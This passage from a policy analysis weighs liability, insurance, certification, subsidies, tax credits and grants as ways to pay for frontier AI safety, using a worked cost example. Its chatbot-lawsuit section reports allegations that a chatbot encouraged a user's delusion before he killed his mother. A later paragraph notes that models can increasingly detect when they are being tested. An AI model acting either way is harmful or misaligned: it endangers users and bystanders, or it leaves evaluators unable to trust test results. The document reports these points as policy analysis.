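The limit on liability is a more basic problem. If the developer in the example owed at most $3.2 billion, and its insurance premium did not depend on its precautions, the measure would save it only $1.6 million a year in expected damages. Weil objects to such a cap for this reason, arguing that it makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. Nuclear operators also need a federal license and must admit federal inspectors, so their safety doesn't depend on the fear of lawsuits. An AI law with the same kind of cap but no comparable supervision could leave the public less safe than ordinary liability does.

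Private insurers offer much less than $100 billion of cover, and some are withdrawing. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. Meanwhile, specialists have begun to sell cover for particular failures. In 2025 Armilla, an AI insurance company, launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market for losses from underperforming AI tools such as chatbots.

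The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover 0.3% of the harm in the example.

### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification

A government can also offer developers protection from liability in exchange for meeting a safety standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private organizations, authorized and overseen by the government, certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would receive protection from lawsuits over harm their customers caused by misusing their models. Several certifiers would compete so that the government could compare different methods, and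 the proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be the most lenient.

This safe harbor is worth more to a developer that expects to lose more in lawsuits. If all the harm in the example came from misuse, protection would save the developer $20 million a year in expected damages. Certification that required the example measure would cost it $45 million a year, net of the gain from customers, so it would refuse to join. It would join if protection also saved it more than $25 million a year in smaller claims. The government could then obtain a precaution against catastrophe by giving up victims' right to compensation for more ordinary harm, such as fraud.

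Critics object that a protected developer has no reason to do more than the certificate requires. Suppose a developer discovers a precaution that would cost $5 million a year and prevent $8 million in expected damages for misuse. It would take the precaution if it had to pay those damages, but the safe harbor removes that incentive. The problem matters more as the standard ages, because developers usually learn about new dangers before certifiers do.

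Negligence law already protects a developer that takes reasonable care, but a jury decides what was reasonable after the harm has occurred. Certification lets the developer know in advance whether its care is sufficient. That certainty may persuade developers to release useful models they would otherwise hold back, but a certifier's mistake can then leave victims with no remedy.

An early version of California's SB 813 offered a similar bargain, in which certification was a defense against claims for personal injury and property damage. Under the final law, how a state-designated auditor's assessment affects safety will depend on how much weight judges and juries give it. If they treat a clean assessment as one piece of evidence, a victim can counter it by proving that the developer ignored a danger the auditor missed, so the developer still has a reason to exceed the standard. That reason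 weakens as the assessment comes closer to deciding the case.

### Chatbot cases and Europe's new rules

The first large group of American lawsuits about general-purpose AI concerns chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot was a product and allowed the case to continue. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones, so no appeals court ruled on it. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product.

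In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the estate of a teenager who killed himself alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch a model one day before a rival. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on mental health. At least seven more complaints against the company followed on one day in November 2025.

Most of these cases concern harm to users. *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed that December, is closer to the problem of unrewarded safety measures. The complaint alleges that a chatbot encouraged a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. If courts make developers pay for such deaths, developers will have a financial reason to protect people who never used their products, at least from harms that investigators can trace through a chat log.

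Legislatures have begun to adjust liability rules for AI. California now prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and it lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability principles.

The EU has gone further with strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. A victim must show a defect, harm and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These provisions address the kinds of difficulties with causation and expert evidence that arise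 in American negligence cases.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but only individuals can claim under it. Businesses, including a company in Hugging Face's position, have to rely on contracts or on each country's negligence rules. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

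## Paying for safety with public money and other rewards

Fines, lawsuits and compulsory insurance make it more expensive for a developer to neglect safety. A government can also make safety cheaper by paying for it. It can pay a developer to take a precaution that the developer would otherwise refuse, or it can pay to produce knowledge that every developer can use. The case for paying for knowledge is stronger, mainly because a government that pays for a precaution often can't tell whether the developer would have taken it anyway.

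### What it takes to change a developer's decision

The example measure costs $50 million a year and is worth $15 million to the developer, so the smallest subsidy that changes the decision is $35 million a year. Offering $30 million would achieve nothing, while offering $50 million would give the developer $15 million more than it needed. The subsidy itself only moves money from taxpayers to the developer, but the taxes that fund it impose a cost on society by discouraging some work and investment. If raising each dollar costs the economy another 25 cents, a $35 million subsidy costs society about $9 million, and the measure's net benefit falls from $50 million a year to about $41 million.

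Suppose the government pays $35 million to each of five developers to adopt a safety measure, and two of them would have adopted it anyway to protect their reputations. The program costs $175 million, of which $70 million goes to those two. Additionality is 60%, and each of the three extra adoptions costs taxpayers about $58 million. The program is still worthwhile, because the three adoptions bring a net benefit of $150 million and raising the taxes costs the economy about $44 million, which leaves society about $106 million better off. If four of the five would have acted anyway, the government would spend $175 million to persuade one developer, and the gain to society would shrink to about $6 million.

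A matching grant, in which the state adds to what the developer spends, is one way to reduce waste, because a company spending its own money is less likely to propose work it considers useless. If the state paid $7 for every $3 from the developer, the developer in the example would contribute $15 million and the state $35 million. But a developer that had already planned to spend the full $50 million would also accept the match, so the state has to verify what the company had planned as well as what it spent.

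The state can also pay for results, for example after a test shows that a filter stops a certain share of attacks. Failed projects then cost taxpayers nothing. To avoid paying developers for what they already do, the state has to measure each developer's starting point and pay only for the improvement. The state also needs reliable tests that developers can't prepare for, just as it does when a law requires a result.

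Competitive bids reveal how little money developers will accept, but the winners may be developers that would have adopted the safety measure anyway. Suppose the state funds the three lowest of five bids. Two developers that would act without payment can bid $34 million each and beat rivals that need $35 million. The state would then spend $103 million for one extra adoption. Bidding works better if the state can first exclude companies that already take the measure or have committed to it. The state must also have more bidders than contracts and check that they haven't agreed on prices, which is difficult in an industry with so few companies.

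### Why knowledge is a better purchase

Publicly funded research can help every developer if the results are published. If the example measure needs $60 million of research, five developers working separately would spend $300 million in total, while a public program would spend $60 million.

Research can remove the need for a subsidy. If it cut the measure's cost from $50 million a year to $10 million, the developer would adopt it voluntarily. The cost of Anthropic's filters fell more than fivefold in about a year. Research can fail, but even if a $60 million project had only a one in ten chance of success, each success would cost $600 million on average, less than four years of subsidies for all five developers.

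More of the money also probably goes to work that wouldn't happen without it, since a company that can't charge its rivals for safety knowledge has little reason to produce it. Unlike in Tsoy's model, the government doesn't have to work out which company in the supply chain to pay. Public money can also pay for the early experiments that should come before a technology-forcing rule.

Publication has drawbacks. A method for controlling models may also make them more useful and so speed up the race, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses may help attackers. Developers can also ignore the findings. If research cut the measure's cost only to $30 million a year, the developer would still refuse it, and the government would also need a rule or a $15 million subsidy.

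### Grants and government testing

Britain pays for both research and testing. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the program's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing power and help from the institute's researchers. The total, about $36 million, is roughly the cost of subsidizing the example measure at one developer for one year.

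The project's funders include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). A shared fund lets companies pay jointly for work that none would pay for alone. But a company that gives to the fund may spend less on its own safety research, and researchers who depend on the company's money may be reluctant to criticize it.

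The AI Security Institute itself tests advanced models. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), gave it a budget of £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reports that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised a further £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits cost a company less than their face value because it gives up computing time, not cash. They also tie the lab's work to the donors' products.

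DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 says the institute tested more than 30 advanced models, secured access agreements with the major frontier developers and built Inspect, a widely used platform for AI tests. This is the department's assessment of its own institute, and it measures activity. A better evaluation would count the dangerous faults that developers fixed and would have missed without the institute's tests. The access agreements are encouraging, since outsiders can't run thorough tests without a developer's cooperation.

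The American testing center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The American center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration recently renamed it. For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration asked Congress to raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). The same request would cut the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), from $1.18 billion to $854 million, not counting projects that members of Congress add. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). If the bill passes, Congress must still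 appropriate the money.

More money wouldn't solve all the center's problems. By November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to AP. Some critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Either way, the lack of published research is a serious loss, because the main argument for publicly funding tests is that everyone can use the results.

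### Tax credits

A tax credit lets companies choose what to research and reduces their tax bill by a share of what they spend on it. The United States already supports research this way on a much larger scale, through a tax break for corporate research and development worth an estimated $67 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lucrative Trump Tax Break for Tech, Pharma Hits Biden-Era Snag* (2025). The tax break isn't tied to safety, so it gives developers no reason to prefer safety research to work on more powerful models.

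Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants an additional 25% tax credit for safety and security research. Under ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), spending would qualify only if it exceeded the previous year's. Developers would have to publish their findings, with security redactions, and maintain a publicly available risk management policy. The credit would expire after ten years.

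The condition on past spending is meant to improve additionality, but it rewards uneven spending if the credit covers only the increase over the previous year. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research and permanently raises this to $120 million. It gets 25% of $20 million, or $5 million, in the first year and nothing afterwards, because its baseline is now $120 million. Over ten years the government would pay $5 million toward $200 million of extra research. A developer that alternated between $140 million and $100 million would do the same amount of research and collect $50 million. A fixed baseline would remove this incentive, but it would become less informative as companies grew.

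A 25% credit would also be too small for the example measure. Even if running costs qualified, the credit would be worth $12.5 million, and the developer needs $35 million, or 70% of the cost. At 25%, a credit changes decisions only about projects that already return at least three-quarters of their cost to the company, so it would do least for precautions that mainly protect strangers. A company with no taxable profit would get nothing that year unless the government paid the credit in cash.

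Arbel, who favors a safety research credit, points to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidized research on medicines for rare diseases. Hundreds of these drugs won approval in the following decades. Drug companies already had plenty of money, so Arbel argues that the credit worked by changing where they spent it, and that a safety credit could do the same inside rich AI companies. The comparison is helpful, but the Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the credit alone can't explain the approvals. Drug companies could also sell the drugs they developed to patients, while the developer in the example recovers only a tenth of the measure's cost from customers.

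*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, combines the credit with a penalty. They estimate that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They would reward safety research and purchases of secure AI products, take back tax benefits from unsafe developers, and spend the recovered money on public safety projects. If refusing the example measure put $200 million in tax benefits at risk, a 17.5% chance of losing them would be enough to change a developer's decision. This could work better than a credit alone, but the government would have to define "unsafe" and prove that a developer met the definition, just as it would for a fine.

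### Prizes, purchase promises and government contracts

A government that can describe the result it wants, but doesn't know who can achieve it, can offer a prize. The government pays nothing if everyone fails. However, entrants must pay for their research upfront and will expect compensation for the risk. If three equally capable teams each had to spend $60 million to compete for one prize, the prize would have to be at least $180 million for them to break even on average. A $60 million grant to one team would be cheaper if the government knew which team to choose.

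In an advance purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a stated standard. Arbel cites Operation Warp Speed, the American program that used federal money and purchasing power to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. Such a promise could let an outside company invest in developing the example measure even if it needed three years of sales to recover the cost and the safety rule might expire after two. The government has to write the standard before it sees the product. If the standard is too loose, the government may have to buy something useless, and if the standard is too strict, nobody will try to meet it.

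Procurement rules can make a precaution a condition of selling AI to the government. A developer that expects to earn $100 million a year in profit from government contracts would adopt the example measure to keep them, while one that expects $30 million would give up the contracts. The government does not have to pay a separate subsidy, though it may pay higher prices or have fewer suppliers to choose from. The condition should apply to the whole company wherever possible. If it covers only the version that the government buys, a developer can take the precaution for that version and leave the public one unchanged.

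Arbel suggests a voluntary "AI Safety Charter" that would give careful developers priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data. Safe harbors are another reward, though victims bear the burden. These benefits don't need a large budget, but they are valuable only to developers that want to work with the government. A government could also use its buying power to demand fewer restrictions on a model, so the effect on safety depends on what officials ask for.

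Arbel would also reward buyers, perhaps with a 10% tax credit for using AI services that have a safety certificate. Foreign developers would then have a reason to qualify, much as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances and cars to benefit from American energy-efficiency incentives. But the credit could cost much more than the precaution it pays for. If only a tenth of Anthropic's reported $65 billion in annualized sales qualified, the credit would cost $650 million a year, 13 times the cost of the example measure. It would also encourage customers to use more AI.

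Honors cost much less. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for safety research, limited to perhaps three organizations a year, and a public ranking of who solves recognized safety problems first. Arbel notes that workplaces in a federal safety recognition program have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but this is weak evidence because a workplace generally needs a low injury rate to join. The model for the medal is the Baldrige award for quality, which carries no cash. A study commissioned by NIST estimated that program's benefits at about 820 times its costs. Those gains came mostly from improvements to companies' own operations, so they don't show that a medal would persuade a company to spend $35 million a year protecting the public. A medal is more likely to influence researchers, who can choose which problems to work on and which company to join.

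### Arbel's case for rewards when mandates are blocked

In April 2026 Arbel argued that the United States had little political appetite for mandates, because policymakers saw AI as a race with China and the industry resisted even mild rules. A tax credit is easier to support because no one has to vote to restrict American companies. Rewards could also produce the tests and safety techniques that a future law would need, and establish good practices that courts might later treat as reasonable care, though Arbel doesn't present them as a complete substitute for rules.

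He also expects rewards to strengthen the position of people inside AI companies who already want more safety, which would change how staff behave when no regulator is watching. One of his examples is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear industry created after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to raise its own standards. That industry already had a federal regulator that could shut a plant down, so the example doesn't show that a safety culture can develop without the threat of a mandate.

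Events since April have weakened the political part of Arbel's argument. Illinois enacted a frontier law in July, and in November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, so more states may now pass mandates. The president could still veto a federal mandate, but could also veto a federal tax credit. Arbel's argument is now strongest for programs that the president would sign into law and that a later mandate could build on, such as research and testing.

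### Objections to paying

Many people will object to paying the companies that create the danger. Grants to universities and independent laboratories largely avoid this objection. A promised subsidy may also delay safety work, because a developer that takes a precaution early could lose the chance to be paid for it. When the government has to pay a developer, it can pay only for measures the developer would otherwise refuse, and require the developer to keep using them for a set period.

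Subsidies can also free up money for more powerful models. A developer that needed its full $35 million payment for the example measure has nothing left over, but the two developers that needed no subsidy can spend their combined $70 million as they like. Arbel replies that companies already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, and that elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies would make no economic sense, especially given the risk to their reputations. This is a fair answer about the effect on the race, since $70 million is little to a company with tens of billions in sales. It is less convincing about wasted money, because a company could simply relabel existing work as safety research. A 25% subsidy on $200 million of relabeled research would bring in $50 million. Arbel proposes outside attestation and audits to prevent this.

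Subsidized computing power is especially easy to divert, because a developer can use the same computers for safety or capability work. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models a race in which developers trade safety against performance. In this model, subsidizing the more careful developer is typically better when its rival sees almost no risk of disaster. When the developers' beliefs about the risk are closer, the right choice is unclear, and subsidizing the less careful one is sometimes better.

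A safety label can also become a less reliable sign of safety if companies receive money for earning it. Arbel concedes that nobody yet has a full set of criteria for certifying AI systems, and would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. His claim that developers can't reliably fake the achievements needed to win prestige is doubtful for rankings based on tests, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A label is more credible when it certifies something an auditor can check, such as whether the developer kept its agents off the internet during tests.

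Public funding can also shrink or end. Congress cut the orphan drug credit from 50% to 25% for tax years after 2017, according to Congress Docket's summary of *Cameron's Law* (2025), a bill that would reverse the cut. In February 2026 Capacity reported that the Alignment Project expected a second round of grants that year, but the UK AI Security Institute later said a similar program was unlikely in 2026. DSIT treats its budget figures as a guide and can move money away from programs that perform poorly. A developer that adopts the example measure only for a subsidy will stop when the payments end. Published research remains useful after its funding ends, so an unreliable budget does less damage when it pays for research. Multi-year commitments also help, especially for laboratories that have to hire specialists.

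### Subsidy compared with mandate

If a law requires the example measure, the developer bears the $35 million shortfall and may pass some of it on to customers through higher prices. If the government subsidizes the measure, taxpayers bear the shortfall. Some people consider this fair because the public receives the protection, but people who never use AI then also pay to reduce a danger that a private company creates for profit.

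The choice between a mandate and a subsidy also affects how many companies take part in the risky activity. Suppose a developer with the same $20 billion in assets and an equally dangerous model would make $30 million a year without the measure. A mandate turns that profit into a loss of $5 million, so the developer drops the model. A $35 million subsidy restores the profit, and the developer continues.

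Even with the measure, this model causes $100 million of expected harm a year, and the developer expects to pay for only $10 million of it. The other $90 million, plus the developer's $5 million loss before the subsidy, costs society $95 million a year. Keeping the model in use is worthwhile only if its users gain more than that beyond what they pay. A subsidy keeps the developer in business whether or not they do. A mandate alone is an imperfect test of whether a model is worth keeping, because a developer with $40 million in profit would stay in business and leave the same $90 million of harm uncompensated.

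| | Mandate | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the $35 million shortfall? | The developer and perhaps its customers | Taxpayers |
| What happens to a barely profitable developer? | It may give up the model | It continues |
| What must the state verify? | That the developer took the measure | That it took the measure and would not have done so unpaid |
| When does the incentive end? | When the legislature repeals the rule or officials stop enforcing it | When the money runs out |

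A subsidy makes more sense when the government wants the activity to continue. A small company might be developing a model that could find new medicines but also help someone make a weapon, and paying for the $50 million measure might bankrupt the company. If the government believes the medical benefits justify the danger that would remain with the measure in place, it can require the measure and pay part of the cost. Otherwise it can require the measure without a subsidy and let the company decide whether the model is still worth building.
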